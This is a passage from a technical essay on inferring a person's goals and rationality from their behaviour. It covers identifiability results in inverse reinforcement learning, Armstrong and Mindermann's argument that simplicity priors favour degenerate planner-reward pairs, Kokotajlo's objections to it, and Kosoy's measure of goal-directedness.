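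Even this experimenter cannot determine the reward's units or zero point. They also cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, because any behaviour is optimal when all rewards are equal. Amin and Singh accept both limits and require the procedure to succeed only for agents that are not indifferent.

They also tested a weaker experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5 on average for the square it estimated worst. If the agent walks to its favourite square, the experimenter can't tell whether it also likes a square on the way. The experimenter can learn that it does if the agent settles for that square in a maze where it is four steps away and the favourite is eleven.

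Cao and colleagues show that, for the Boltzmann planner, two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. Two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors can also be enough.

The snack example shows how a difference in patience helps. Let the person have a sister with the same tastes and the same λ, but with a discount factor of 0.25, and suppose she takes the snack on 94.7 per cent of mornings. The logarithm of the odds of choosing the snack over the office is 1.39 for the person and 2.88 for the sister. The gap of about 1.50 comes entirely from how heavily each of them discounts the value of being at the office:

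(0.9 − 0.25) × V(office) = 1.50

So V(office) is 2.30, and the pay is worth 2.20. The observer did not need to assume that leaving is worth 0, but still cannot tell whether the start is a pleasant place to be, because adding the same amount to both the snack and the walk affects neither sibling's choice.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general condition. Identification fails if shaping the reward function with one potential in one environment, and with a different potential in the other, can produce the same new reward function. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this condition into a test computed from the transition probabilities. For two discount factors in one environment, they subtract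 each action's transition matrix from that of a reference action and stack the results. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has a rank (the number of independent rows) one less than the number of states, which means the available actions must differ enough in where they lead.

In some environments, observing any number of agents does not fully identify the reward function. Suppose the state includes the weather, which nobody's actions affect. Then one can add any bonus for sunny days to the reward function without changing what anyone does. Rolland and colleagues prove that a variable of this kind always prevents full identification. Not knowing the bonus does not matter to a helper who cannot affect the weather either. Rolland and colleagues also study when a reward function produces the best behaviour in a new environment even if it is not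 the true one.

Measurement error is a more practical worry. If the sister's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.25, the log-odds would differ by only 0.023. An error of 0.01 in that difference would shift the estimate of V(office) by one unit. Cao and colleagues warn of this instability in general, and Rolland and colleagues note that small errors in the transition probabilities can change the result of the rank test. A reward function may therefore be identifiable in theory and still fail the test of stability.

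### Hidden goals and hidden policies

An observer who sees only a few episodes may also be unsure of the policy. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, separate this uncertainty from uncertainty about the goal behind the policy. They assume that the observer knows how the person would act under each candidate goal. Let G be the goal, Z the behaviour that it leads to and ξ the sequence of states that the observer sees. Then

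H(G | ξ) = H(G | Z) + H(Z | ξ)

H(G | Z) measures aliasing, in which different goals lead to the same behaviour. H(Z | ξ) measures ambiguity, in which different behaviours lead to results that look alike. More observation of the same kind can reduce ambiguity but not aliasing. If a hundred equally likely goals lead to only two behaviours, the observer can learn at most one of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the goal. For an observer who already knows the complete policy, as in the snack example, aliasing is the only remaining source of uncertainty about the goal.

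Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured ambiguity and aliasing in 50,000 simulated states where a person with one of five goals took a single action. The observer began with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal and learned 0.50 bits on average. Ambiguity accounted for 1.69 of the remaining bits and aliasing for 0.14. This ratio isn't necessarily typical, because each simulated goal was a different outcome. Goals that differ only in circumstances that never arise would produce far more aliasing.

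An observer who knows how a person plans can infer their goal even if the person is bad at reaching it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a control panel with its wires crossed, so that somebody who pursues one outcome always gets another. An observer who knows the wiring learns as much about the goal as they would if the wires were not crossed. Similarly, a person who reliably chose what they hated most would reveal their preferences as clearly as anyone else to an observer who knew they did this.

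### Known goals and an unknown planner

Suppose instead that the observer knows the reward function and wants to find the planner. The policy shows only what the planner does with that reward function.

As counted in the previous section, four possible policies and three possible reward functions allow 4³ = 64 planners. Seeing the policy for one known reward function leaves 16 of them, seeing it for two leaves four, and only seeing it for all three leaves one. For instance, if we know that the person's reward function is the one in reading A, we can tell that they do well for themselves in this environment. They might plan just as well for other goals, or they might take snacks out of a habit that happens to suit them.

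Some systems let an observer see more of the planner because they accept a goal as an input. Such a system has a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. This gives a partial view of the planner, limited to the goals that somebody can request. For example, a warehouse robot might fetch whichever item a worker names. Watching it fetch a hundred different items shows whether its skill is general or confined to a few routes.

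Treating the requested goal as the robot's own is an assumption. The request is also part of the robot's situation, so we could equally describe the robot as having one permanent goal, to do what workers ask, or as caring about something else that obedience happens to serve. The theorem that every reward function fits every policy also applies to the larger policy that takes the request as an input. We can therefore infer the planner from a goal-conditioned policy only if we assume that the request sets the goal.

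### Recovering a model of the world

Richens and colleagues accept that assumption and prove that a sufficiently capable goal-conditioned policy contains an accurate model of its environment. Their proof requires an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and probabilities that do not change over time. It also requires that the agent choose its actions without randomising, see the state fully, and be able to get from any state to any other. The snack example does not meet the last condition, since it ends after one or two moves.

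Each goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent has to succeed with a probability at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent maximises anything or has consistent preferences.

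Their method works by offering the agent bets about its own environment. Suppose a commuter can take a bus that arrives on time with a probability P that the observer wants to find. The observer asks for a goal that the commuter can satisfy in either of two ways: take the bus a hundred times and be on time at most k times, or take it a hundred times and be on time more than k times. The commuter has to commit to one of these with their first action. If P is 0.7, a capable commuter will usually commit to "more than k" when k is 50 and to "at most k" when k is 90. The k at which the choice flips, divided by a hundred, is an estimate of P. Repeating this for every action and every pair of states recovers the whole transition function, with an error of no more than

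√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A hundred bus rides need a goal of depth 201. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. For a much weaker agent, which succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the error bound is 0.14 at this depth and 0.05 at a depth of 2,001. So even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large compared with a small P, and an agent can meet the standard without having learned about them.

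Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities if it pursues only immediate results. The planner in reading B is similarly short-sighted, which suggests that its beliefs about what happens after the next step would be equally hard to recover.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that they see only in part. A randomising agent has to satisfy δ < 1/2, because an agent offered two incompatible alternatives can toss a coin and do at least half as well as the best possible agent without knowing anything about the world. When δ is below 1/2, coin-tossing is not enough, and the agent's preferences between the bets are informative. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than in the original theorem. For the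 bus, with the same hundred rides and δ = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.07. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be capable at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

These results infer an agent's beliefs from its competence. The estimate is close to the truth because an agent that was badly wrong about the bus would choose the wrong bets and fail. The results are therefore little use for finding the false beliefs that explain someone's mistakes, such as the person's belief that the road to the office is closed. They also require observations of behaviour under many goals. The medical system that Bellot and colleagues describe has one known objective, and its behaviour fits two different sets of beliefs.

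### When beliefs and utilities are both unknown

Richens and colleagues can treat an agent's choice between bets as evidence about probabilities because they know the agent cares only about achieving the goal. If an observer doesn't know how much the agent cares about each outcome, the same choices have several explanations, even when the agent is perfectly rational.

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because how much a person values a prize (its utility) may depend on what turns out to be true (the state), such as whether it rains. Suppose a farmer is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £10 if it stays dry. She may think rain has a probability of 0.5 and value money equally in either case. Or she may think rain has a probability of 0.8 and value money four times as much in dry weather, when her crops are failing.

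| | Probability of rain | Utility scale if it rains | Probability of dry weather | Utility scale if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rain expected | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

A rational farmer weighs a prize by the probability of the state multiplied by that state's utility scale. Both products are 0.5 in both rows, so the two farmers make the same choice between any two bets on the weather. The same is possible with any probabilities other than 0 and 1, not just 0.8, because one can find utility scales that keep the products the same.

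New evidence does not distinguish the two farmers either. Suppose the sky clouds over, and both think clouds are twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. Each then doubles the weight on rain relative to dry weather, so they still make the same choices.

Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed adding evidence about what the farmer would choose if the probabilities were given. If she imagines that a fair coin will decide the weather, the farmer who values money equally in both kinds of weather is still indifferent between the tickets, while the one who needs money in a drought prefers the dry-weather ticket by four to one. Once the observer has found the utility scales, they can work back to her actual beliefs. But nobody can make a coin decide the weather, so this evidence consists of answers to a hypothetical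 question. The observer also has to assume that she values money in the imagined case as she does in the real one.

The usual alternative is to assume that the value of a prize does not depend on the state. This yields a single set of probabilities, but only by convention. It would attribute even chances to both farmers, including the one who expects rain.

The snack example contains the same confusion. Suppose the person plans perfectly, values the snack at 0.3 and believes that the road is open with probability q. Going to work earns them nothing if the road is closed, so they take the snack whenever 0.9 × q × pay is less than 0.3. Someone who values the pay at 1 and thinks the road is open with probability 0.25 makes the same choice as someone who values it at 0.25 and is certain the road is open. The first person would go to work if they learned that the road was open, while the second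 would still take the snack.

### How much the future counts

The discount factor raises a similar difficulty. Economists who estimate people's preferences from a series of choices, such as when to replace a car or retire, usually use a model much like the Boltzmann planner. Rust (1994), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that such choices do not determine both the rewards and the discount factor without further restrictions. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much an economist has to fix in advance. The choices determine the remaining rewards if the economist already knows the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the reward for one reference action in each state.

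The discount factor has to be on that list because changing it can reverse which reward a person seems to prefer, even when their behaviour stays the same. One example is the person who takes the snack on 80 per cent of mornings and collects the pay on 90 per cent of visits. If λ is still 1 and walking and leaving are worth 0, a discount factor of 0.9 implies that the snack is worth 3.46 and the pay 2.20, as before. A discount factor of 0.25 implies that the snack is worth 1.96 and the pay still 2.20. Both accounts fit the observed percentages exactly, but in the first the person prefers the snack, and in the second they prefer the pay but are too impatient to fetch it.

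Magnac and Thesmar showed that an economist can sometimes recover the discount factor from a circumstance that changes future rewards but not immediate ones. Suppose that on some mornings the person knows the office is paying more, and on those days they collect the pay on 99 per cent of visits. The value of being at the office rises from 2.30 to 4.61. The person should then go to the office on 67 per cent of those mornings, up from 20 per cent, if their discount factor is 0.9, but on only 31 per cent if it is 0.25.

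This works only if the snack is worth the same on both kinds of morning. An observer who sees the person go to work on 67 per cent of the better-paid mornings can still maintain that the discount factor is 0.25 by supposing that the snack is worth 0.47 on those mornings instead of 1.96.

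## Whether simplicity selects the intended pair

An observer who does not know how a person plans has to assume something about planners, and preferring simple explanations seems the least controversial assumption. Scientists already rely on this preference, known as Occam's razor, and it involves no claims about goals or mistakes. A method that learns nothing when all hypotheses are equally probable can often learn a great deal when simpler ones get a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann note that favouring simplicity therefore usually solves the problem posed by theorems like the one showing that every reward function can fit every policy, but they argue that it does not do so here.

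Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are almost as short as a compatible pair can be. They also argue, without a proof, that the intended pair is a good deal longer. If they are right about both, an observer who looks for the simplest compatible pair will find a degenerate pair or another that is no better.

### Six operations and a reasonable language

The measure of simplicity is description length, K_L, counted in bits. The first step uses six operations, each of which should need only a short program.

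| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner p | the pair (p, 0), with a reward of 0 everywhere |
| f₂ | a reward function R | the pair of the greedy planner and R |
| f₃ | a pair (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | a pair (p, R) | the sign-flipped twin (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | a policy π | the planner that always returns π |
| f₆ | a policy π | the reward function R_π, which gives 1 for following π and 0 otherwise |

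Even the greedy planner takes little code, because it only has to go through the available actions and remember the best one so far.

Chains of these operations turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Given such a pair, f₃ works out the policy, f₅ turns the policy into a planner that always returns it, and f₁ adds a reward of 0. The result is the indifferent pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define four chains:

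- F₁ applies f₃, f₅ and f₁, and gives the indifferent pair.
- F₂ applies f₃, f₆ and f₂, and gives the greedy pair.
- F₃ applies F₂ and then f₄, and gives the anti-greedy pair.
- F₄ is f₄ alone, and gives the twin.

A chain may make a pair's shortest description longer. The largest increase that any of the four can cause, for any pair, is the F-complexity of the language:

max over (p, R) and i of [ K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) ]

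A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c bits. This excludes the trick language in which "0" encodes one favoured pair, because flipping that pair's signs would increase the program's length from one character to an enormous number.

The proofs are short. Let (p, R) be the simplest compatible pair. F₁ turns it into the indifferent pair and adds at most c bits, so

K_L(indifferent pair) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c

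F₂ and F₃ give the same bound for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, so all three pairs lie within c bits of the shortest compatible pair.

F₄ turns a pair (p, R) into its twin (−p, −R) and adds at most c bits to its length. Applying F₄ again recovers (p, R) and also adds at most c bits, so the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c bits. This holds for every compatible pair, including the intended one.

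This step depends mainly on the claim that c is small. Any general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some c, because one can write the four chains as programs and attach them to the program for the original pair. Armstrong and Mindermann do not calculate c for any language. They call a language reasonable if its c is one "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

A NeurIPS reviewer of an earlier draft by Armstrong and Mindermann objected to this. The draft used one constant to cover several inequalities, so the constant could be large. It also placed the degenerate pairs only within a set of the simplest pairs, whose size grew exponentially with the constant. By the reviewer's formula, ten more bits in the constant would make the set about a trillion times larger. The reviewer asked for upper bounds but expected the central claim to survive.

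### Running time and other repairs

Short programs can be very slow, so counting running time as well as length might exclude the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair looks vulnerable because its reward function runs the policy to check whether an action matches it, and the greedy planner computes the reward for every action. With 1,000 possible actions, the pair runs the policy 1,000 times to make one choice.

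Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that take this into account. Let l be the length of a program and t the number of steps needed to run the planner on the reward function. The measures are the smallest possible values of

l(planner) + l(reward) + log t  and  l(planner) + l(reward) + t

Running the policy 1,000 times instead of once adds only about 10 bits under the first measure, but about a billion under the second if one run takes a million steps.

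The indifferent pair avoids the problem on both measures. Its planner doesn't use the reward function, so the pair takes about as long to run as the policy. No compatible pair can run much faster, because running a compatible pair is one way of running the policy.

The greedy pair can also be made fast if the planner can read the source code of the reward function. The planner first checks whether the code has the form "run this policy and return 1 if the action matches". If so, it runs the policy once and copies the answer. Otherwise it compares the actions in the usual way. It still returns the same policy as the ordinary greedy planner for every reward function, but it is fast on the reward function in this pair. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, but the indifferent pair is enough to cause the problem without it.

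Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who republished Armstrong's original article, pointed out that the proof applies specifically to simplicity measured by description length. Machine-learning engineers favour simple models by other means, known as regularisation. The proof does not clearly cover those, though Shah still thought it suggestive.

Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner does not help select the intended pair, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners.

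Some people have proposed instead that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, which put all their content in one half. But Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one can mix these pairs by using a simple rule to divide the states into two groups, with the mixed pair indifferent in one group and greedy in the other. In the snack example, the planner could take the snack at the start whatever the rewards are, and choose the highest next reward at the office. The reward function would give 1 for collecting pay and 0 for everything else. In a larger environment, moving the dividing line can split the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion.

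Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the mixed pair may not be the simplest one that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to suppose that the intended pair is simpler. They also complain that most people who suggested equal complexity wanted to escape the theorem and had no principled reason to expect equality. That complaint seems justified, because a person could have a few strong desires and many odd habits of thought, and the assumption of equal complexity would be wrong for them.

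A more promising suggestion, from a reader of Armstrong's article, is to look for a simple reward function and a planner that is effective at achieving it. He noticed that his version tends to find simple intermediate aims instead of the final goal. Vanessa Kosoy's score, covered in the next section, also combines simplicity with effectiveness.

### The conjecture about the intended pair

Nothing so far rules out the intended pair also being among the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not. For a human policy and a reasonable language, they expect any pair that fits human judgements about rationality to be well above the minimum length. They cannot prove this because nobody has a formula for the intended pair, so they offer three arguments.

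The first concerns how detailed people's mistakes are. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers before saying what they would pay for various goods. The irrelevant digits changed the amounts, an effect called anchoring. An intended pair has to imply not just that anchoring exists, but how strong it is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, it implies a figure for the person's regret in every state.

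The degenerate pairs imply much less detail about the person's mistakes. Regret is always 0 under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and under the anti-greedy pair the person makes the same maximal mistake at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people easily overlook the detail in the intended pair because they judge each other's mistakes without effort. They compare this to social skills, which feel simple but are very hard to program.

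But the policy might already contain all this detail, so the second argument is that the intended pair needs information the policy lacks, because judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people depart from the standard theory of rational choice. Their participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Question order can also affect what people say about their own values. A decomposition therefore carries information about the culture, personality and recent history of whoever made it.

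This argument is weaker if an observer would accept any reasonable planner-goal pair. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. Singling one out takes about 10 bits, so each could be 10 bits longer than the policy requires. Those extra bits would divide each pair's prior weight by about 1,000, but the 1,000 pairs together would have about as much weight as one pair without the extra bits. Disagreement among sensible judges is then a difficulty only where the pairs they choose would lead a helper to do different things. The information that separates all the reasonable pairs from the unreasonable ones still counts fully against the reasonable ones.

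The third argument is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer goals and mistakes from behaviour. The most explicit attempt is the economists' theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose rationally, so their choices reveal their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an acceptable approximation in many cases. But it breaks down when someone fails to achieve a goal they could have achieved, because they may not have wanted to fail. They describe the long search as indicative, not as proof.

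The draft that the NeurIPS reviewer saw had a formal version of this step, which assumed that a program for both the policy and the person's biases must be longer than a program for the policy alone by more than five times the constant. The reviewer called this a strong assumption with no justification and suspected that five was chosen to make the proof work, but found the assumption convincing after reading an explanation. The later version still leaves the claim as a conjecture.

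### Kokotajlo's objection

In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo published a reply in which he accepted the first step but disputed the second. He proposed the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy.

The theorems about degenerate pairs are consistent with this. A program for the indifferent pair must contain some program for the policy. If the shortest program for the policy works by running the intended planner on the intended reward function, then the indifferent pair contains both, plus a line of code that hides them. The indifferent pair would then be slightly longer than the intended pair, so a search from short programs to long ones would find the intended pair first.

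A chess program shows how this could happen. A list of its moves in every possible position would have more than 10⁴⁰ entries, but the rules of chess, a search procedure and a reward of 1 for winning take perhaps a few pages of code. Nobody knows a shorter way to generate the same policy, and the code divides into the planner and goal its designers intended. In the snack example, the list is shorter. The policy consists of two choices, which take two bits to write down, while reading A needs code for a perfect planner. Whether the hypothesis is plausible for humans depends on which of these cases they resemble.

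Kokotajlo then argued that none of the three arguments for the conjecture does much to undermine his hypothesis. The intended pair may be extremely complex, but so is the human policy, which comes from a huge, messy neural network in a very varied environment. Anything that generates the policy will therefore be long, and only relative length matters. He also denied that a pair must be longer than the policy if it contains more information. Even the shortest method of generating the policy contains facts that the policy does not determine, since other methods would have produced the same behaviour. Yet that method is by definition no longer than the policy's description length.

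Armstrong answered with an analogy to two files, each compressed as far as possible. One unpacks into a picture, and the other into the same picture plus a second one that is large and detailed. The second file has to be bigger unless we can work out the second picture from the first. The first picture stands for the policy and the second for the person's biases. A program for the intended pair lets us compute both, so it must be at least about as long as the shortest program for both together.

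Kokotajlo replied that the analogy assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the shortest program for the policy already uses the intended pair, describing the biases takes almost no extra code. Armstrong agreed that a simple route from the policy to the biases might exist. But he thought somebody had to give a reason to believe in it, and he took the failure to find one as evidence against it. He also conceded that the first step of the argument has much stronger formal support than the second.

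The failed search seems fairly weak evidence, because philosophers and economists were looking for a method they could use, and a method can be simple to describe but impossible to carry out. Suppose Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true and somebody knows the length of the shortest program for the policy. They could run all programs of that length side by side until one of them outputs the policy, and then read the planner and the reward function off it. This simple procedure would take far longer than the age of the universe.

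How people's brains work is probably better evidence. Shah, who commented on Kokotajlo's post, said he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove what they did. Armstrong likewise regards the split into planner and reward as a stance that an observer adopts, not a natural fact about the world. If nothing in the brain corresponds to the split, as something in a chess program's code does, there is no particular reason for the shortest program to contain it.

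Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly for a reason close to Shah's. He expected a better science of the mind to describe people in terms of many components, which would not automatically divide into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components a helpful machine should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass, and they might never agree.

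He also worried about strange short programs. Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws might simulate our universe and write out a person's policy in conspicuous letters. "Run that universe and copy the letters" could then be a very short program for the policy, although it has nothing to do with how the person thinks. A simplicity measure that also counts running time might exclude this program, and Kokotajlo thought such a measure suits finite minds better anyway. Armstrong pointed to the result about running time and the indifferent pair. Kokotajlo answered that the second step could fail for that measure too, for the same reason.

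He did offer one everyday case in which simplicity seems to work. Somebody says they care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. They might really care about the poor and have a list of special excuses, or they might want to be thought of as caring. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but the second is simpler, and many people would believe it for that reason.

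### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws, L, acting on initial conditions, C, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate pairs can produce E too. The initial conditions could be empty and the laws could be "E happens", or the initial conditions could be all of E and the laws could do nothing. The first step of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to these pairs too, and the three arguments for the second step have counterparts: the true laws are complex, they contain more information than the history, and physicists have not finished looking for them. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that Occam's razor can't lead us to the laws of nature.

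One answer is that choosing the wrong theory in physics does less harm than choosing the wrong account of someone's preferences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short essay by Armstrong, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. This theory and Einstein's make the same predictions, so no observation will ever change their relative probability, and it hardly matters which one an engineer uses. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine that acts on one may behave very differently from a machine that acts on the other.

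A comment on the essay gives two examples of the danger. A machine might conclude that someone who drinks coffee every morning would rather not, and drinks it because of some limitation. It might also conclude that the same person wants heroin, since people who try heroin then behave as if they want it, and that the person is mistaken not to have tried it. Each conclusion fits the person's present behaviour when combined with a suitable account of their irrationality.

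The contrast with physics is only partial. Another comment on the essay points out that someone who cared about angels might act differently depending on which theory they believed. Kokotajlo pointed out that besides predictions, physicists want to know what would have happened if, say, somebody had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the laws are just "E happens", nothing would have changed.

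Shah agreed that such questions require a decomposition, and he accepted that the argument applies to physics too. He doubted that a search by description length alone would find laws that give correct answers about what would have happened. If it did, he thought, it would be because the universe really runs on a simple law that holds whatever the initial conditions. He did not expect to find such a law in people, so on this view physics has a better chance of escaping the argument.

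Physicists also have an advantage that does not depend on simplicity. They can see the same law act on many conditions, and they can create new conditions by experiment. An observer of a person sees the planner act on only one reward function, which is hidden, and nobody can replace it to see what the planner does with another. Another reader of Kokotajlo's post made much the same point, and it is probably the best reason for treating the two cases differently.

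### How much a few bits matter

A common way to turn Occam's razor into a prior is to give each pair a probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the pair's length in bits. Each additional bit then halves the probability.

| Difference in length | Odds in favour of the shorter pair |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 |
| 10 bits | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 40 bits | about a trillion to 1 |
| 320 bits | about 10⁹⁶ to 1 |

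A 40-character line of code takes up 320 bits at the usual 8 bits per character, or 40 bits if it could be compressed to one bit per character. A pair that is only a line longer can therefore be overwhelmingly less probable. Two pairs of "comparable complexity", in the sense of the theorems, may differ by up to c bits, which leaves an observer undecided only if c is very small. If c is 10 or more, Occam's razor may strongly favour one pair, which may or may not be the right one.

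Let w be the number of bits needed to turn the shortest program for the policy into the indifferent pair, and let g be the number of bits by which the intended pair is longer than that program. The odds in favour of the intended pair over the indifferent pair are then 2^(w − g) to 1. Suppose w is 10. If g is 0, as Kokotajlo's hypothesis implies, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the intended pair. If g is 10, they are even. If g is 20, they are about 1,000 to 1 against it. In these terms, the conjecture is that g is much larger than w.

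Nobody has measured either quantity for a person. No general method could do so exactly, because description length is not computable. Writing a program for a pair puts an upper limit on the pair's description length, but there is no general way to prove that no shorter program exists.

The sign-flipped twin raises a separate problem. Armstrong thought that Occam's razor gives no reason to prefer a pair over its twin, and that other subjects don't have this problem. Kokotajlo replied that one can add a pointless twist to any theory and then cancel it out, so if the razor gave no reason to reject such twists, it would be useless in every subject.

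His reply works when the rival is plainly a theory with something added, like the angels. With a twin, it is often unclear which pair has something added. For somebody who tries to be in as little pain as possible, the intended pair is a planner that maximises and a reward equal to minus the amount of pain. In the twin, the planner minimises and the reward is the amount of pain. In a language where "minimise" is as short as "maximise", the twin is shorter because it has one fewer minus sign. For somebody who pursues pleasure, the intended pair would be shorter. The razor may favour one pair in each case, but which one depends on whether the goal is easier to write as something to increase or something to reduce.

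The direction of a small gap would matter to the helper with the car. If a 10-bit gap favours reading B over its twin, driving the person to the office has an expected regret of 0.9/1,025, or less than 0.001. If the same gap favours the twin, a helper who trusts the prior leaves the person where they are, and the person loses 0.6 if B is true.

Shah argued that if N decompositions have about the same complexity as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is roughly 1/N. Kokotajlo answered that many of the rivals are modified versions of a simpler theory and therefore longer. Kraft's inequality supports him if each modification is a piece of code that marks its own end and is placed in front of the program for the intended pair. All the modified versions together then have no more weight than the intended pair, so it keeps at least half of the probability they share,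 however many modifications there are. This result does not cover rivals that are shorter than the intended pair or built without it.

Armstrong was not very worried by the degenerate pairs, since two bits of information are enough to exclude them, for example that people have some preferences and that they are neither always rational nor always anti-rational. He was more concerned about other pairs that are almost as bad and also fit this information. Excluding those takes more information, and he expected that by the end one would have specified the intended pair by hand.

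How soon that happens again depends on g. A pair that is g bits shorter than the intended one starts with 2^g times the intended pair's probability. If each additional fact about people halves the weight of the remaining rivals without reducing that of the intended pair, about g facts are needed to make up the difference. Ten facts would be easy to supply, but a million would amount to a written theory of human psychology, which is roughly what Armstrong predicted.

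### How much depends on the language

All these lengths depend on the programming language. If changing the language can alter the length of a pair by up to k bits, it can alter the gap between two pairs by up to 2k bits. If k is 100, a pair that is 10 bits shorter than another in one language could be 210 bits shorter in a different language, or 190 bits longer. For everyday programming languages, k may well be in the thousands, although most gaps would change by much less than 2k.

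In ordinary prediction, this dependence fades as evidence accumulates, because a false theory that is short in the chosen language will eventually make wrong predictions and lose its initial advantage. Compatible pairs always make the same predictions about the policy, so no amount of data about the policy can correct the odds that a somewhat arbitrary choice of language gave them.

One would therefore like to restrict the choice to reasonable languages, but Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem. Their own definition, c-reasonableness, is enough for the theorems about degenerate pairs and twins but does not settle the conjecture about the intended pair.

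Suppose we add one instruction to an ordinary c-reasonable language, and this instruction turns any human policy into its intended pair. The four chains F₁ to F₄ need no more code than before, so the new language is still c-reasonable and the degenerate pairs are still close to the minimum. But the intended pair is now only one instruction longer than the policy, so it is also close to the minimum, and the conjecture is false in this language.

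Most people would say that using such a language is cheating, because somebody has built human psychology into it. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong made the related point that splitting behaviour into preferences and rationality is simple for anyone who already has a human understanding of other minds, and complex for anyone without it. People can't easily switch this understanding off, so the intended pair will always feel simple to them. Writing the extra instruction in an ordinary language would take as many bits as describing how people recognise one another's goals and mistakes, and nobody has estimated that number.

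## Scoring a goal by how hard it is to achieve

The simplicity theorems rank planner-reward pairs by length and ignore how well the policy achieves the goal. Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposes a score that takes this into account. If a policy achieves a simple goal so well that only a complex policy could match it, she counts this as strong evidence that the policy pursues that goal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she says she argues the opposite of Armstrong and Mindermann's view that we cannot infer a system's utility function from its behaviour alone.

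### Building the definition

Kosoy describes an agent by a utility function U and a prior ζ, which represents its beliefs about how the environment responds to its actions.

Every policy π is optimal for some prior ζ and some utility function U, so defining a goal-directed policy as one that is optimal for some such pair would count every policy as goal-directed. U can reward the agent only when it does what π does, or ζ can assign high probability to disaster after any departure from π. For example, sitting still all day is optimal for someone who is sure that the floor will explode when they stand up.

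A stricter test requires U and ζ to be much simpler than π, which excludes utility functions and beliefs that contain a copy of the policy. But this seemed to exclude everything else as well. "The optimal policy for U and ζ" is itself a description of the policy, so

K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + a constant

and π can never be much more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain it.

Kosoy's first solution was to count computing resources as well as length. Finding the best move in chess can take an enormous search, even though checking who has won is easy. Her measure, C, treats a policy as a program that builds a circuit, which then chooses the actions. C combines the length of the program, the time and memory it needs to build the circuit, and the time and memory the circuit needs to run, each with its own weight. C uses the logarithms of the times, so a brute-force search through all strings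 of n bits adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program. If each doubling of time adds one bit, a search through 10⁴⁰ chess positions adds about 133 bits to a policy's C.

Under her definition, π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some ζ and U for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

"At least as well" refers to expected utility given the beliefs ζ. The condition covers every policy that does at least as well, not only π, so needless complexity in π doesn't raise the goal's score. A person who commutes by an elaborate route has a complex policy, but a simple one would get them to the office just as well.

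Since π does as well as itself, g is at most C(π) − C(U). The policy in the snack example has only two choices, so it is too simple for any goal to score well, and g cannot help an observer choose between readings A and B.

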